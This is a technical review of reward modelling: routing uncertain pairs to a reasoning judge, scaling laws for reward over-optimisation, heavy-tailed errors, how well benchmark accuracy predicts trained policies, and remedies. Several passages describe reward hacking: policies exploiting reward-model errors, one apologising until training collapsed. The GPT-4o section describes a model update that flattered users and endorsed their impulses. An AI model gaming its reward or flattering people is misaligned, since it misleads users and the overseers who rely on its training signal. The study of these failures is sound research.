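On RewardBench, sending 42.5 percent of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gained 86 percent of the accuracy it could add. On RM-Bench, which has more maths and code, sending 44.1 percent gained only 69 percent. Both runs took a little over half as long as sending every pair. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the method saved a smaller share of time than of calls, but choosing pairs by uncertainty was still more accurate than choosing them at random for the same time. In RewardBench's Chat section, the two models together reached 98.3 percent, higher than either alone (95.8 for the reward model and 95.5 for DeepSeek-R1).

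The benefit was less clear when the team trained a policy. The policy wrote four answers to each of about 19,500 prompts, giving six pairs per prompt and about 117,000 in total. With the reward model alone, the trained policy beat a GPT-4 baseline on 28.1 percent of the Arena-Hard prompts. Sending 18.3 percent of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8 percent, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5 percent. The margin of error is about two points, so we can't conclude that the routing helped. The team also didn't train a policy on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts alone, so we don't know how much improvement was possible.

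### One model for quick and slow verdicts

Wu and colleagues put both steps into one model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It keeps its vocabulary layer, so it is a generative model even when it answers quickly. They first trained it on 20,000 pairs to give the right label, A or B, as its first token. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason whenever the word "tie" follows the instructions. A program switches the model to reasoning by appending that word, and the model can reuse its earlier computation on the text.

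The program asks for reasoning only if two signs of doubt appear together. The probabilities of A and B must be close, and the model must also give noticeable probability to tokens other than A and B. The team set both thresholds at the average values for training pairs that the quick verdict got right, and used the same thresholds on every benchmark. These are the results for the 8B model:

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
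|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| Always reasons | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| Reasons when unsure | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Tokens saved | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% |
| Time saved | 44.0% | 35.2% | 9.5% |

The mixed method was as accurate as reasoning about every question and used 22.5 percent fewer tokens on average. Most of the saving came from easy questions. On JudgeBench, the model rarely had high confidence in its quick verdict, so it reasoned about nearly every question.

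The paper also reports that on 18.1 percent of the JudgeBench pairs, the quick verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong. Choosing perfectly between the two would give 90.3 percent accuracy, which the paper treats as a sign that the two modes complement each other. But if two judges with accuracies of 65.1 and 72.4 percent made errors independently, at least one would be right on 90.4 percent of pairs. The result therefore looks much like chance, and it gives little reason to think that a better switching rule could get close to 90 percent.

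A discriminative model can come close to these results without writing out reasons. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3 8B averages 83.2 percent on the three benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for the mixed method. It needed 26 million training pairs, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000. Reasoning made the clearest difference on RM-Bench, where the mixed method was 5.3 points ahead.

Escalation depends on the faster model being uncertain about pairs it might get wrong. Of 14,632 test pairs, the model settled 5,687 without reasoning and got 214 of them wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of those. That is a low rate, but it comes from fixed benchmarks. A policy in training could move towards answers that the faster model confidently overrates, and those answers would never reach the slower judge. Wu and colleagues didn't train a policy with their model. Xu and colleagues did, but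 they report only how many pairs they sent to DeepSeek-R1, not how often their model misjudged the rest.

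## What happens when a policy is trained against the score

A few ranking errors lower a reward model's benchmark accuracy only slightly, but the same errors can do much more damage when a policy is trained against its scores. Training reinforces high-scoring answers, and many of those score high only because the reward model overrates them.

### Why small errors grow

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. This reward model ranks 75 percent of pairs correctly. The average error is zero for a randomly chosen answer, but not for one chosen for its high score. The highest-scoring of 16 answers scores, on average, 2.5 points above the mean, and half of that is error. For the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, the average is 4.6 points above the mean, of which 2.3 are error.

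Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when errors are bell-shaped, the share of a high score that comes from quality equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. Under this rule, quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter, but more slowly than the score.

In experiments, however, quality often falls after a while. The simple model leaves out distribution shift, which occurs when a policy changes enough to write answers unlike those in the training pairs. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the score may keep rising with length well after the extra text stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised more and more until the training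 run collapsed.

### The gold model experiment

Measuring this rise and fall with human judgments would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it labelled the one it scored higher as better. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one. They then used the gold model to score the policies' answers.

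The team measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning charges for this same quantity. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

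best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how much the policy gains at first, and b describes how quickly errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

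The table compares illustrative values of b = 0.3 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-N formula, with a set to 1. The trained reward model's own score rises roughly in proportion to d, here by 1.2 points per unit.

| N | d | Reward model's own score | Gold score, b = 0.3 | Gold score, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
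| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

With b = 0.3, picking from 1,000 answers gives a worse result than picking from 16, although the reward model's own score is much higher. The result peaks at d = a/(2b), which corresponds to 43 answers here. Reducing b by a third moves the peak to about 1,400 answers and raises its height from 0.83 to 1.25. A developer who sees only the second and third columns can't tell where the peak is.

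### Model size, data and the penalty

In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies trained against them peaked later and higher. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helped, but repeating the same data didn't. One pass over 8,000 comparisons brought the ranking loss on held-out pairs down to 0.655, while four passes over 2,000 left it at 0.684, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives.

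The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The team tested only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence isn't a good way to compare the two methods. They looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the reward model's score instead, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score.

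The penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It acted like stopping the training early, which a developer can do without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model also makes mistakes. In one example, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles, which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. All the models had the same GPT-3 design, and the ensemble experiments showed that related reward models share errors. The gold score can't reveal an error that the reward model and the gold model both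 make, so true quality may start to decline earlier than these curves suggest.

### What later measurements added

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. To study the effect of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula, it varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 answers.

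The peak rose in line with √(log M), so the returns from more comparisons diminish quickly. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6, and the same gain again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Plain log M fit almost as well, explaining 99.0 percent of the variation, and by that formula the same gain would take about 150 million.

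The team also derived the formula from a simplified model in which quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. There, the gain in quality can't exceed

s × √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. The KL term limits even a perfect reward model. The other term limits what the comparisons can teach. Developers should therefore let the policy move further only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. This advice still needs testing in real training, since the experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy.

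Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. According to Aouad and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion in that study. This need not conflict with Gao's result for policy size, because in these methods the policy is also the implicit reward model, and Gao found that larger reward models do better.

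### When a few answers have enormous errors

The penalty on distance is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

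Imagine a policy that gives its usual answer nearly every time. With a small probability of 10/t, it instead gives an answer whose score is at least t. Those rare answers add at least 10 points to the average score, whatever t is. The cost in KL divergence depends on how often the starting policy would have produced such an answer:

| Threshold t | How often the policy gives such an answer | KL if the starting probability is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL if it is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
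|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, the extra 10 points always require about 10 units of KL divergence. With a heavy tail, the divergence required shrinks towards zero as the rare answers become rarer and more extreme. The last policy in the table is almost identical to the starting one, so the penalty is tiny. Its ordinary answers are no better than before, and its rare ones score a million only because of an error.

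Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the starting policy have a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality has a light tail, the average quality of such policies can't rise meaningfully above the starting level. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, in which case quality might still improve.

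They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy's quality grow without bound. But the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. A reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on the answers that a policy learns to write, so light tails don't prevent the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

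To see whether reward models' scores have light or heavy tails, the researchers examined two models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot, the larger model's scores looked roughly bell-shaped. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were less clear but still compatible with a light tail. The researchers then searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 and required 13.35 units of KL divergence. So neither model seems to have the heavy-tail problem, though two models are a small sample. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the scores, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail.

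### Whether pairwise accuracy predicts the result

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, because training a policy with every candidate is expensive. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this works. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the labels each time. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the improvement in gold score from optimising the other model's score by the improvement from optimising the gold score directly.

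Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. Accuracy on maths pairs predicted improvement on maths prompts moderately well for best-of-N (0.61) but hardly at all for reinforcement learning (0.15). All the errors in this experiment came from randomly flipped labels. Real reward models also have systematic errors, such as a preference for length, which a policy can exploit more easily.

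Malik and colleagues ran a larger test comparing RewardBench 2 scores with results on real tasks. For best-of-N, each of 113 reward models picked one of 16 answers from Tulu 3, an open chatbot with 8 billion parameters whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The picked answers' average result on seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot with proximal policy optimization. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Five of the 17 show the pattern. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

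| Starting model of the reward model | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

RewardBench 2 identified the bad reward models, including those deliberately trained on flipped labels, but it was nearly useless for comparing decent ones. Nine reward models started from a version of Tulu 3 and were trained on data that included Tulu pairs, whose prompts matched those used in reinforcement learning. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and higher-scoring reward models did not tend to produce better policies.

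The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 answers, but the policies trained against them barely improved. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy, and advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model. Three reward models are too few to establish a general rule, and the cause is still unclear. The reward models picked well among the starting policy's answers, so the problem probably began once training had changed those answers.

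The two studies agree that accuracy predicts best-of-N better than it predicts reinforcement learning. This makes sense because best-of-N only selects from answers that the starting policy already writes. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy's answers, and the reward variance affects how quickly the policy learns. The larger correlation in Malik's best-of-N test may simply reflect a wider range of reward models.

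Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's answers differ from those in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues tried testing the reward model on answers from the starting policy, but the correlation for reinforcement learning rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and for best-of-N it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Choosing pairs from the right part of the quality range helped more. The most informative pairs compared a very good answer with an average one for reinforcement learning, and an average answer with a poor one for best-of-N.

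In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the top reward models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained using those models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes generative reward models that were more accurate on validation tasks when they wrote out their reasoning first. That advantage shrank and often reversed when the models were used to train a policy.

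Accuracy can be a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality, partly because it counts every misranked pair equally. Swapping two mediocre answers may do no harm, while scoring a terrible answer above a good one can ruin a policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each mistake by its likely harm to training. The weighted versions of accuracy usually predicted the policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

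### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public failure of this kind involved user ratings rather than ranked pairs of answers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said that May that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

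A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the incident isn't evidence against pairwise comparisons or the ranking loss, but it shows how an error can get past a developer's tests. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The trial had the same weakness as the reward, since both relied on users' immediate reactions.

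### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Ensembles and grouped scores can limit over-optimisation. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to make the reward model itself harder to exploit by putting two output layers on the same network. One returns the usual single score and learns from preference pairs through the ranking loss. The other predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the ranking loss plus the squared errors of these ratings.

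The ratings come from HelpSteer2, and the two layers can be trained on different answers. Both layers use the same hidden state, so the regression forces the network to represent several qualities in it, which the ranking layer can then use. After training, a developer can use the ranking score alone, which still takes one pass.

With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 preference pairs, joint training raised the ranking score's average accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2 to 71.0 percent. Most of the gain came from Safety, which rose from 66.2 to 81.1 percent. The ratings layer also improved, from 55.8 to 65.4 percent.

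The team then optimised policies against these reward models, using a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. When the policy's prompts came from the same source as the preference pairs, reinforcement learning against the ordinary reward model produced the familiar pattern in which that model's own score kept rising while the gold score rose slowly and then fell. With joint training, the gold score rose throughout, as it did in best-of-N selection from up to 405 answers and when the preference pairs came from a different source than the prompts.

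Joint training uses extra human ratings, which could explain some of the improvement. The team partly tested this by training a ranking model and a ratings model separately and combining their scores. The combined score did not break down in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-N it did worse than the ordinary reward model because the ratings model was weak. Sharing one network therefore seems to add a benefit beyond that of the extra data. But with the larger Mistral model and preference pairs from a different source, even the ordinary reward model showed no clear over-optimisation, so joint training may matter less for stronger models.

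Zhang and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that a high ranking score guarantees that the predicted ratings average at least a certain value. This protects less than it seems to, because the ratings are predicted from the same hidden state as the score. An unusual answer that causes an error in one layer's output could cause an error in the other's too.

### Retraining on fresh answers

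A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers, train a new reward model on them, and continue training the policy against it. Stiennon and colleagues had already included this loop in their procedure for summaries. If a policy has started to apologise in every answer, people can mark those answers down, and the next reward model can learn to do the same.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

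b × d × log k

With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, a single round gives a gold score of 3.1. A second round adds 2.1, a third 1.2 and a fourth 0.9. These diminishing gains are a prediction that Gao and colleagues didn't test, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* presents them as something the analysis revealed. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. But a policy that has already improved may have less left to gain, while the labels for each round still cost money.

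The prediction also leaves out errors that new data can't fix. Retraining helps with errors that appear when the policy moves away from the training pairs, but if labelers prefer the wrong answer, for instance because it agrees with them, the new comparisons will contain the same preference.
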